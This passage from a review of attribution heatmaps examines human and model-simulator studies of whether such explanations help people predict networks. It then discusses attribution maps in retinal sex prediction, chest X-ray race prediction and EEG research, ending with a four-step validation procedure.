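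Only 12 of those 23 successful participants could name the rule. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to read the shape under the heatmap without being able to put it into words, since abstract lines are hard to describe. That would be enough for someone who only needs to predict what the AI will do, but a researcher who wants to know how male and female retinas differ needs the rule. Even with perfect heatmaps, nearly three in four people failed to state a very simple one.

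Participants' sense of how well they understood the AI did not reliably predict their accuracy. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was barely above chance, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct heatmaps. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but in most other cases the correlation was close to zero. Developers will therefore learn little about whether an explanation helped by asking users.

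Accuracy may have levelled off because the researchers spoiled the heatmaps by shifting the marked window. At 55% overlap, the window has moved by 13.5 points. If the peak was in the middle of the original window, it is now almost at the edge of the heatmap, and the line under the heatmap's centre is one of the peak's slopes. This slope rises if the window moved left and falls if it moved right, while the reverse is true for a valley. Because the direction of the shift was random, participants could not tell the class from the slope. A heatmap with the same overlap that was too wide but still centred on the peak might lower accuracy much less. The 70% level is therefore not a general threshold for attributions.

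Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study also can't show whether the bad ones misled people or merely failed to help. It used one format, and the participants were online volunteers with a university degree, about a third of whom reported a technical background. The AI was never wrong, so any heatmap that was accurate about the AI was also accurate about the task.

### Whether better scores mean more useful maps

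Colin and colleagues ran forward simulation experiments with trained networks and 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart by shape. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

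The leaf task comes closest to one where people have no intuition, and the maps helped there. After the first round, people who had seen plain gradient maps predicted 83.2% of the network's answers, compared with 70.1% for people who had seen no maps. A control group saw maps that were made without the network and showed whatever was eye-catching in each picture. This group predicted 72.0%, so the gain didn't come simply from having a map to look at. After the third round, people who had seen gradient maps predicted 82.4%, and people who had seen no maps predicted 78.6%. The maps may mainly have helped people learn sooner what they could also learn from examples.

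No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that people needed to know what to look for, not just where. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This is discouraging for retinal photographs, because a man's optic disc looks much like a woman's.

The researchers also gave each method a deletion score. Methods with better scores were not more useful and were, if anything, slightly less useful. Plain gradients were among the least useful maps for the husky network and among the most useful for the leaves. But there were only six methods per task, and deletion scores are themselves flawed. The result could mean that people don't benefit from faithful maps, or that deletion scores don't identify them. Baer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by setting the correctness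 of each heatmap themselves.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a network's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training pictures with that label. On everyday objects, people with Grad-CAM maps were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people with no map. People whose maps came from a program that outlines the main object without using the network scored 72.1%. Since they did about as well with maps that contained nothing about the network, the task can hardly reward faithfulness. People who saw the similar pictures did best, at 76.1%.

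On dog breeds, which most participants didn't know well, heatmaps from a method called extremal perturbation reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. Grad-CAM made no significant difference. The heatmaps often marked a broad area of the dog's body, which doesn't help someone who can't tell the breeds apart.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on each picture with three automatic scores for its heatmap, including the pointing game. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. People were often right even when the heatmap missed the object. All three scores measure overlap with a box that a person drew around the object, so the results are evidence against using plausibility to judge usefulness, but they don't address removal tests. The measured correlations are also probably too low, because each picture with a given kind of map received only about two answers,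 based on the study's numbers, and that gives only a very rough measure of how much the map helped.

### A placebo for explanations

Attributions can seem to help people when the benefit comes from something else on the screen. To guard against this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used bar charts of random importance scores as a placebo. They showed 796 people pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate in practice. Both models would be used in New York, but one had been trained on listings in Los Angeles.

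Some participants saw SHAP scores. Others saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, two kinds of linear model. The researchers used one set of data with 19 numerical features and a larger one that added eight more, mostly categories. The table gives the share of correct choices:

| Explanation | 19 features | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
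| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP's 69.5% is nearly 20 points above guessing, but the placebo of random scores accounts for about half of that gain. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with no useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the listing displayed, which would be right in five of ten cases for the first set and six of ten for the second. Those rates almost exactly match the placebo results, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

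The results for the ridge weights are more troubling, because these weights are the model and can't be unfaithful to it. On the larger set, people who saw them chose correctly less often than people who saw random bars, so a correct attribution can leave people worse off than a meaningless one. One possible reason is that the weights distracted people from the displayed error without giving them anything useful in its place. The pattern reversed on the smaller set, so these results don't show that linear weights generally mislead people.

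### Following a model one cannot judge

Even people who learn to predict a model may not learn when it is wrong. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that people can't learn this from an explanation without knowledge of the subject. The attribution comes from the model alone, and the model has already made the best prediction it can, so the attribution tells someone who knows nothing else about the subject nothing more about whether that prediction is correct. The paper's example is an alien who knows no human language and sees that a classifier relies on the word "basketball" when it files an article under sport. The alien can learn to predict the classifier but can't tell whether basketball is a sport.

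The conclusion is slightly too strong. Predictions made with 55% confidence are usually wrong more often than those made with 99% confidence, so the alien could use an explanation that revealed the model's confidence. But reporting the confidence directly would work just as well, without any attribution.

In one experiment, 242 people decided whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on the person's age and education, a prediction from a made-up AI, and a highlighted feature. One group saw the features renamed "A" and "B", so they couldn't rely on intuition about age and education. This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the group that saw the real names.

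The lower figure is partly due to the study's design. In half of the eight cases, the AI contradicted what most people believe about income, so someone who followed that belief and ignored the AI would still agree with the AI 50% of the time. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the highlighting caused the agreement. But people who couldn't judge the AI mostly went along with it. A doctor reading a map of a retinal photograph may do the same, however impressive the map looks.

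Chen and colleagues suggest adding information to explanations that the model can't provide, such as its error rate in similar cases. In a system for detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, the explanation could include the model's accuracy when "Chicago" is the highlighted word, say 90%. Calculating this figure requires true labels but no intuition. A retina team could report the network's accuracy separately for photographs where the map highlights the disc and those where it highlights the vessels, and a doctor could use the two figures without knowing why they differ.

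### Experts and models as the audience

Most participants in these studies were lay people who practised for a few minutes. Experts might get more from attributions, but there is little evidence yet. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their study with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar training pictures were right 76.7% of the time. These researchers were experts on the method rather than the subject, and five people are too few to support a conclusion. Subject experts have an advantage only where their knowledge covers what the model uses.

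A program could also read the attributions. An automated auditor could compare a million maps, which would be too tedious for a person, and could detect patterns too faint for people to see. Testers can measure whether attributions help such a program by using a second model in place of the human participant.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, did this with film reviews. A "teacher" model labelled reviews as positive or negative, and "student" models learned to imitate its labels, including the wrong ones. In the training reviews, an attribution method had marked the top 10% of words, and one way of training pushed the student's attention towards them. During the test the students saw no marks. The table gives the share of the teacher's labels that one student predicted after training on 1,000 reviews, beside the comprehensiveness of the same marks:

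| Marked words | Student's accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | not applicable |
| Random words | 90.6% | 0.04 |
| Position gives away the label | 82.8% | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 0.17 |
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 0.28 |

The marks that revealed the label hurt this student, as they should, because it didn't have them during the test. LIME had the best comprehensiveness but didn't help. Across all students and tasks, the students' rankings of methods had an average Kendall's coefficient of 0.39 with the rankings from comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Rankings from different students and ways of training agreed slightly better with one another, at 0.52.

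Pruthi and colleagues also tested 30 human students in three groups. Those who had seen random marks correctly predicted 75.0% of the teacher's labels, compared with 69.0% for those who had seen attention weights and 68.0% for LIME. With about ten people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. So there is no sign yet that attributions that help a student model also help a person.

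Two details make the gains harder to interpret. First, one student, an older type of network, predicted 71.1% of the labels after 4,000 reviews without marks, 75.8% with random marks and 78.1% with attention weights. About two-thirds of its improvement therefore came from having marks at all, perhaps because predicting the marks gave the student extra practice. Second, the teacher classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, so marking words like "superb" should help a student imitate it whether or not the teacher relied on those words. In a separate experiment, people marked words to justify their own ratings. These marks contained no information about any model, but they raised a student's accuracy at predicting the ratings from 75.5% to 81.5%. The student test therefore rewards data-directed correctness as well as faithfulness.

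### Language models bring their own intuition

Researchers still use this design. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) extends it to translation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a separate student for each kind of attribution and uses the student's accuracy to estimate how useful the attributions would be to people. Its students also see the attributions during the test, on the grounds that highlighted input contains no extra information, but the trick with the first and second word shows that a highlight's position can reveal the answer.

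A large language model can take the test without any training, because it can read the examples and explanations in its prompt. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that such models mostly solve the task themselves. The researchers chose test texts so that the model under study was wrong on half of them. A language model that gave the correct class for every text would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% after seeing only the class names, with no examples or explanations, so they must have repeated at least 40% of the studied model's mistakes. Adding LIME scores or other explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly.

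Language models standing in for human participants may already be able to solve the task without an explanation, just as people can recognize animals in photographs. One remedy is to rename the classes "Class 1" and "Class 2", so that the language model has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the original class name. Such an "explanation" beat every other concept-based method, although it contained nothing about how the model being explained makes its decisions. They recommend including one in evaluations to detect this problem, and using new or difficult tasks that language models can't already solve. Their experiments used fairly small language models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models may make better use of explanations, but they will also be better at solving the task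 without them.

The wording of an attribution also affects how much it helps. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their first answer. Naming the most important sentence improved its predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most important word changed them by about one point at most, even though the same attribution method produced both. When Hong and Roth trained student models instead, the attributions that had helped GPT-5-mini most did not reliably help the students.

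They also gave GPT-5-mini the written reasoning of the model whose answers it had to predict. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

### What a test with a model learner can validate

That comparison would improve the student test too. A tester could train two networks to be equally accurate while relying on different features, and then give a student the wrong network's attributions. If these help the student as much as the right network's, the student is learning the task from them. If only the right network's attributions help, they contain information about that network which the student can use. The tester doesn't need to know what a correct attribution looks like, so the test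 suits retinal photographs, including those where the signal is spread faintly over thousands of pixels.

A student's success would not show that each score is correct or that people can use the map. A student can learn from a map that is consistently wrong. If a method always highlighted the area just left of the one that mattered, a student could learn to look to the right, but a person would study the wrong tissue. A student's failure is also ambiguous, since GPT-5-mini was able to use important sentences but not important words.

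The most direct way to test whether correct attributions help an automated auditor is to compare how well it does its real job with correct attributions, random ones and none. Predicting a network's outputs may not be that job, since the auditor can get them by running the network. If its job is to find errors, it needs true labels for at least some of the cases.

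## Retinas, X-rays and brain recordings: tasks experts cannot check by eye

Networks can predict a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, recorded race from a chest X-ray and, slightly better than chance, how excited a person feels from a brain-wave recording. Specialists have little idea what the networks could be using in any of these tasks. Researchers have drawn attribution maps for all three. A few maps led to findings that anyone can check without a network, while others led to no findings. The outcome depended mostly on what the researchers did after drawing the maps.

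### Where the retina maps point

Poplin and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen man's photograph gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing gives 0.5. Korot and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs. Their network classified sex correctly for 86.5% of new photographs from the same source and 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital.

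Poplin's group made its maps with smaller, less powerful networks, which it trained separately for each prediction and used only for this purpose. The maps therefore don't describe the network that scored 0.97.

Other groups have since made maps for the same task. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) used occlusion with grey squares in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) used photographs from Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), the group that had earlier tested ophthalmologists on the task, studied diabetic patients in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The table shows what each group's maps highlighted. The percentages for Poplin's maps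 are as quoted by Delavari and colleagues. The fovea is the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, and the macula is the area around it.

| Study | What the maps highlighted |
|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | Optic disc (78% of maps) and vessels (71%) |
| Korot and colleagues | Optic nerve and large vessels |
| Dieck and colleagues | Area around the disc (80%) and centre of the macula (about 50%) |
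| Betzler and colleagues | Optic disc and its surroundings |
| Delavari and colleagues, healthy eyes | Disc, vessels and, to some extent, fovea |
| Delavari and colleagues, diabetic eyes | Macula in women, disc and vessels in men |

The disc appears in every row, but this agreement may only reflect how prominent it is. The disc, the large vessels and the macula are the main landmarks of any retinal photograph, and Korot's specialists used them to decide whether a photograph was readable. A method that marked whatever stands out would mark them too, and both of Delavari's studies multiplied Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, which tends to trace outlines. Maps from a network trained on shuffled labels would have helped to show whether prominence explains the agreement. Delavari's group trained such a network for the healthy eyes, but only to confirm that its accuracy was no better than chance.

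### Diseased foveas and missing discs

Korot and colleagues also looked for evidence that didn't depend on an attribution map. Of the 252 Moorfields photographs, 108 showed disease at the fovea. The network got 69.4% of these right, compared with 85.4% of the other 144. The researchers suggest that the fovea matters to the network's predictions.

Age and sex don't explain the gap, since age made no difference to accuracy and men and women had foveal disease about equally often. But the network learned from mostly healthy eyes, so a diseased eye is off-distribution, like a photograph with a grey hole. Eyes with disease at the fovea may also have damage elsewhere, because diabetes can harm vessels across the retina. A fairer comparison would use eyes with equally severe disease that spares the fovea. If the network did just as badly on those, the gap would be no evidence about the fovea.

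Caveats like these get lost easily. A review by Wu and Liu (2022), *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, lists the fovea, optic nerve and vessels together as the regions Korot's study identified, although the fovea came from this comparison and the other two from maps.

Betzler and colleagues ran a kind of removal test with real photographs, using 649 test images that left out the disc because the camera had pointed away from it. The AUC was 0.69 on these images and 0.87 on all test images, which made the researchers more confident that the disc is the main structure the network uses. The test avoids grey patches, but a photograph without the disc also lacks the thick vessels that emerge from it. The network may also have been trained on few such photographs, since even among images of the outer retina, only about one in ten left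 out the disc. The AUC of 0.69 is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the rest of the retina must carry some information about sex.

### From a region to a measurement

The next step is for someone to propose what differs about the region. Dieck and colleagues noticed that covering the centre of the macula often changed the model's output, and guessed that the fovea's size, shape or distance from the optic disc might indicate sex. To test this, they drew boxes around the fovea and the disc in 15,000 photographs. The measurements for men and women overlapped so much that they were of little use for telling the sexes apart.

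The vessels near the disc were more promising, because the angles between them did differ between men and women. The researchers taught this difference to players of an online quiz, who scored 54% on average. The best players scored around 70%, and the network scored 82.9%. Either the angle is a small part of what the network uses, or people judge it badly by eye.

Another of their tests didn't need a map. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that a network could detect. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they have no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it evidently doesn't need the patchwork.

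Dieck's group was replying to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues, who had started from clinical knowledge instead of a network. Yamashita's group measured properties such as vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colour around it in just over a hundred photographs, and combined them to predict sex with an AUC of 0.78. Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's group tested about 40 properties on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the 40 were related to sex, two would pass the usual 5% threshold on average. They add that nobody knows whether a network uses the same properties.

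*Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* later used measurements of this kind to identify sex correctly in 80.4% of photographs. The paper contrasts this with 97% for AI, but that figure was an AUC of 0.97, not the share of correct answers. Korot's model had an AUC of 0.93 but was correct only 86.5% of the time, so the real gap is probably smaller. The fundus sex index paper also found that, within each sex, people with more masculine retinas tended to have longer eyeballs, so some of the measured differences may be side effects of eye size. Eye size does not explain every sex difference, since *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports thinner retinas in women even after adjusting for the eye's length.

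### Fourteen guesses, tested twice

Delavari and colleagues used separate photographs for each stage of their study of healthy eyes. They trained a network, studied pictures of what it responded to, and wrote down 14 specific predictions, such as that the area around the disc is darker in men. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, kept nine that succeeded, and tested those on another 400. Five held up. (By the paper's own figures, a tenth prediction, about vessels in the macula, also passed the first round but is missing from the second.)

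Some of the results show that the second round was necessary. The effect size here is the difference between men and women divided by the standard deviation.

| Measurement | Effect size, first 100 | Effect size, next 400 | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
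| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every effect shrank after the first round. Some of the measurements that do best in a small sample do so by chance, so a team that had relied on the first round alone would have reported a sex difference in optic disc size.

Five may still be a generous count. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because each prediction specified a direction. But with two-sided tests and the same correction for multiple testing, only the branches, the branching points and the brightness around the disc would have passed.

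The researchers then taught the confirmed differences to people. Each question showed a man's and a woman's retina side by side. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists picked out the man's 51.6% of the time, which rose to 65.9% after about 15 minutes of training. Thirty-one people who had never worked with retinal photographs improved just as much. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a more recent review, still states that human experts cannot discern sex in a retinal scan, which now seems true only of experts without this training.

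The share of correct answers on such pairs estimates the same quantity as the AUC, so people's equivalent AUC rose from about 0.52 to 0.66. Delavari's network reached 0.73 on one set of photographs and 0.66 on another, and Poplin's reached 0.97. The five differences may account for much of a weak network's above-chance performance, but they leave most of the best networks' unexplained.

The attribution maps account for only part of even this result. They highlighted the disc and the vessels, but the idea that men's vessels are more prominent came from a different tool, which altered photographs until the network classified them as more male. The alterations added thick tubes that looked like vessels. Nobody checked how many of 14 guesses would have succeeded if ophthalmologists had made them without seeing the network's pictures. The training also included 50 practice pairs with feedback,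 so practice alone might explain some of the improvement. Nobody tested whether the network uses the difference in brightness around the disc by lightening that area in men's photographs and running the network again.

The diabetic study stops at a hypothesis. Its maps highlighted different regions in men and women, so the researchers suggested that diabetic women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and diabetic men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. They had matched the two groups for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of eye disease, so those factors don't easily explain the result. Doctors could test the hypothesis without a network by counting cases of both conditions in men and women with diabetes.

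### X-rays and a signal that is everywhere

Radiologists widely believe that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the team treats as a social category rather than a biological one. The AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.91 on image collections not used in training.

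The team listed what might give race away and tested the candidates one by one:

| Possible explanation | What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density (mammograms) | Density and age, without the image | 0.61, against 0.81 with the image |
| All of the patient's details | Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 at most |
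| Dense bone | X-rays with the brightest pixels clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of the candidates comes close to explaining the networks' success. However, a network trained on data with equal disease rates in each group reached only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute something, but balancing a dataset often means discarding much of it, which would also lower accuracy. The tests also depend on accurate measurement, and Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether some bone remained visible after the clipping.

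They then looked for the signal in the image itself. One filter removed everything except fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Another filter removed the fine detail, and performance fell sharply only when the blur was severe. Networks could predict race better than chance even from images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

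The researchers also could not trace the model's performance to one part of the X-ray. When they covered the regions that the attribution maps highlighted, the AUC fell but never below 0.67. When they divided each X-ray into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference to performance, and in most cases the model did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image.

This resembles the OR model from the section on removal tests, so an occlusion map that covered one square at a time would correctly be almost blank. But the networks given a single square were also trained on single squares, so their success shows where the information is without showing which squares the original network used.

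Gichoya and colleagues conclude that they could not isolate the features responsible. Their maps highlighted particular regions, but the occlusion test showed that an explanation based on those regions would have left out a lot. The test would have been more informative if they had also occluded random regions of the same size for comparison.

When nobody can find the pixels that matter, researchers can intervene on a network's internal numbers instead. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) does this with networks that read retinal photographs and chest X-rays. It finds the combinations of internal numbers that separate men from women and older patients from younger ones, erases them, and measures how much worse the network's features become at predicting disease. As a control, it repeats the procedure after giving each patient the sex and age of another patient chosen at random.

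In one test with RETFound, a large network trained on retinal images, erasing sex and age from the features lowered the score for detecting glaucoma by 0.019 across all patients. Among matched patients, the score fell by only 0.003, which could easily be chance. This suggests that the original score relied slightly on differences in glaucoma rates between sexes and age groups, and that the erasure did little damage to the signs of the disease itself. Such a test can reveal a suspected reliance on sex even if nobody knows what sex looks like in the image.

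### Brain recordings and a positive control

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used a transformer version of layer-wise relevance propagation to study LaBraM, a network pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG recordings. Unlike the retina and X-ray researchers, they began with a positive control, a task on the same kind of data for which they knew what a correct map should show.

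Each heartbeat creates an electric field that reaches the scalp and is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. LaBraM, trained to detect heartbeats in the EEG, reached a balanced accuracy of 75%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing gives 50%.) In every training run, the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart, low on the back of the head.

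If the map had highlighted the forehead, the researchers would have had good reason to distrust the method. The method's success here is more convincing than success with a planted watermark, because the signal occurs naturally in real recordings. But the signal is simple and has one obvious location, so the control gives less assurance about patterns spread over many electrodes.

### Left fist, right fist and the eyes

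In the second task, people clenched their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, when a target appeared on that side of a screen. LaBraM had to tell left from right. The researchers trained it in three ways, five times each. Only two of the 15 networks had balanced accuracies above 70% on new people, and most of the others were close to guessing.

The maps of the failed networks highlighted electrodes near the eyes. The researchers suspect that people looked towards the target and that the networks learned to use eye movements instead of signals about the hands. They call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

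This explanation is incomplete, because if people's eyes reliably followed the target, eye movements should have helped the networks with new people too. Eye movements also produce much larger voltages than brain activity, and methods related to gradient times input can give large signals large scores. So the maps may show where the signals were largest rather than a rule the networks had learned.

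The two successful networks relied on electrodes at the sides of the head. These lie closer to brain areas that other researchers have linked to eye movements than to the areas for the hands, so even these networks may not have been reading intended hand movements. To test this, the researchers removed five electrodes on each side and trained 20 new networks. They trained another 20 on only those ten electrodes and 20 on all of them:

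| Electrodes available | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only the ten suspected ones | 63.5% |
| All except the ten | 58.4% |

The difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant (p = 0.028), and the ten electrodes alone did nearly as well as the full set, so the maps had helped the researchers find a useful part of the data. But the researchers didn't remove ten other electrodes for comparison, and an electrode picks up activity from more than one source. Tracking people's eyes, or showing every target in the centre of the screen, would better test whether eye movements are responsible.

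The researchers also ran a removal test on the best of the original networks, using 596 recordings. They replaced the signals of up to ten electrodes with an average value and computed AOPC, the average fall in output. The sign of the network's single output number gives its answer, so they counted any movement towards the opposite answer as a fall.

| Order of removal | AOPC (higher is better) |
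|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, separate map for each recording | 0.804 |
| Relevance propagation, one averaged map for all | 0.393 |
| Gradient times input, separate maps | 0.340 |
| Gradient times input, one averaged map | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.052 |

The comparison is fair because all the scores describe the same network and output, although it covers only one training run. It clearly favours relevance propagation. It also shows how much averaging loses, which matters because the brain maps the researchers interpret are averaged.

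### A possible marker of arousal

The third task had no known answer. People in virtual reality moved a thumb on a touchpad to report how excited they felt, and LaBraM predicted whether their arousal was above or below their own median. Its balanced accuracy was about 55%, no better than that of an established method without a neural network.

The maps were still consistent across training runs. They highlighted P6, an electrode towards the back right of the head that earlier studies had linked to arousal. They also highlighted a cluster near the top of the head, over areas that control movement. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues propose that this cluster reflects a readiness to move that comes with arousal, rather than the thumb movements themselves, because people also used their thumbs to report how pleasant they felt, and the maps for that task didn't highlight the cluster.

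The second task makes a good comparison, though people may move their thumbs differently when they rate excitement. The researchers compared each electrode's relevance with that of all the others across 15 training runs, and 15 of 60 electrodes stood out, including the whole cluster. But all 15 networks were trained on data from the same people, so the test shows that retraining produces the same map without showing that the pattern would appear in other people.

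The scores also changed sign between runs, although the same electrodes stood out each time, so the researchers interpreted only the size of the scores. Averaging over recordings could explain the sign changes. Suppose an electrode adds 3 to the output whenever the network answers "high" and subtracts 3 whenever it answers "low". If a network answers "high" for 55 of 100 recordings, the electrode's average score is 0.3. If another network uses the electrode in the same way but answers "high" for only 45, the average is −0.3. The sign would then depend only on which answer the network gives more often, and an important electrode would average zero if the answers were evenly split. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would avoid this problem.

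Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues warn that people interpret heat maps subjectively, that most comparisons of attribution methods on EEG have used other types of network, and that LaBraM does not yet model EEG reliably. They declined to interpret the maps for pleasantness because several highlighted electrodes lie close to muscles of the face and neck. The next step for the arousal marker would be to record new people who report their excitement without using their hands, and to look directly for a difference at the marker's electrodes.

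### Four steps from a map to a finding

Between them, these studies contain a procedure that doesn't require anyone to know what the map should look like:

1. Run a positive control. Train the same kind of network on similar data to do something with a known answer, and check that the attribution method finds it. The EEG group did this with heartbeats.
2. Retrain the network several times and keep only what recurs. A pattern that appears once may be an accident of training.
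3. Change the suspected feature and nothing else, and compare the result with an equally large change elsewhere. Covering squares of an X-ray and removing electrodes are examples, though both lacked the comparison.
4. Turn the map into a prediction that could fail, and test it on new people, preferably by a measurement that doesn't involve the network. Delavari's group did this with 400 new photographs.

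None of the studies completed all four steps. The retinal study of healthy eyes had no positive control for its maps and never changed the suspected features to see how the network responded. The X-ray team never found a candidate feature for the fourth step, and the EEG group has not yet applied that step to its arousal marker.

Doing the steps in this order can save work. A positive control takes one more round of training and can keep a team from measuring vessels in hundreds of photographs because of a faulty map. The fourth step takes the most work, but only that step can establish a fact about retinas or brains rather than about a network.

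### When a laboratory can make the change

Genetics allows a stricter version of the fourth step. A network can predict how active a gene will be from the DNA around it, and a laboratory can change a single letter of that DNA and measure how the gene's activity changes. Researchers can then compare the measured effect of each mutation with the attribution score for the letter it changed.

Such an experiment tests the attribution and the network together. The scores will match the measurements if the attribution describes the network correctly and the network describes the cell correctly. A mismatch doesn't show which of the two failed. To find out, researchers also need to give the network the mutated DNA and record how its prediction changes. Suppose that each number below is a fall in the gene's activity:

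| Attribution score | Network's own change | Laboratory measurement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Both are right |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | The network is wrong about the cell |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | The attribution is wrong about the network |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | The attribution is wrong about the network but matches the cell |

Someone who saw only the first and third columns could not tell the fault in the second row from the fault in the third, and would count the last row as a success. Chance could produce one such match, but it is unlikely to produce a close match over hundreds of letters.

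The middle column also sets a standard for the attribution method. If the network's own changes correlate at 0.6 with the measurements, a method that reports those changes perfectly will also score 0.6. That score is therefore no reason to criticise the method, but a score of 0.3 would mean that it had lost information that the network had.

Attribution scores can be fairly compared with laboratory mutations only if both replace a DNA letter in the same way. A score that compares the letter with a blank doesn't predict the effect of swapping A for G. Redundancy can also mislead, because mutating one of two interchangeable stretches of DNA may have no effect in the cell or in the network.

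DNA has a clear advantage over photographs because a mutated sequence is still ordinary DNA, while a photograph with a region removed no longer looks natural. Retinal researchers can't darken the tissue around a living patient's optic disc to see how a network's output changes, so they have to look for people in whom the change has occurred naturally, as Dieck's group did with Turner syndrome.
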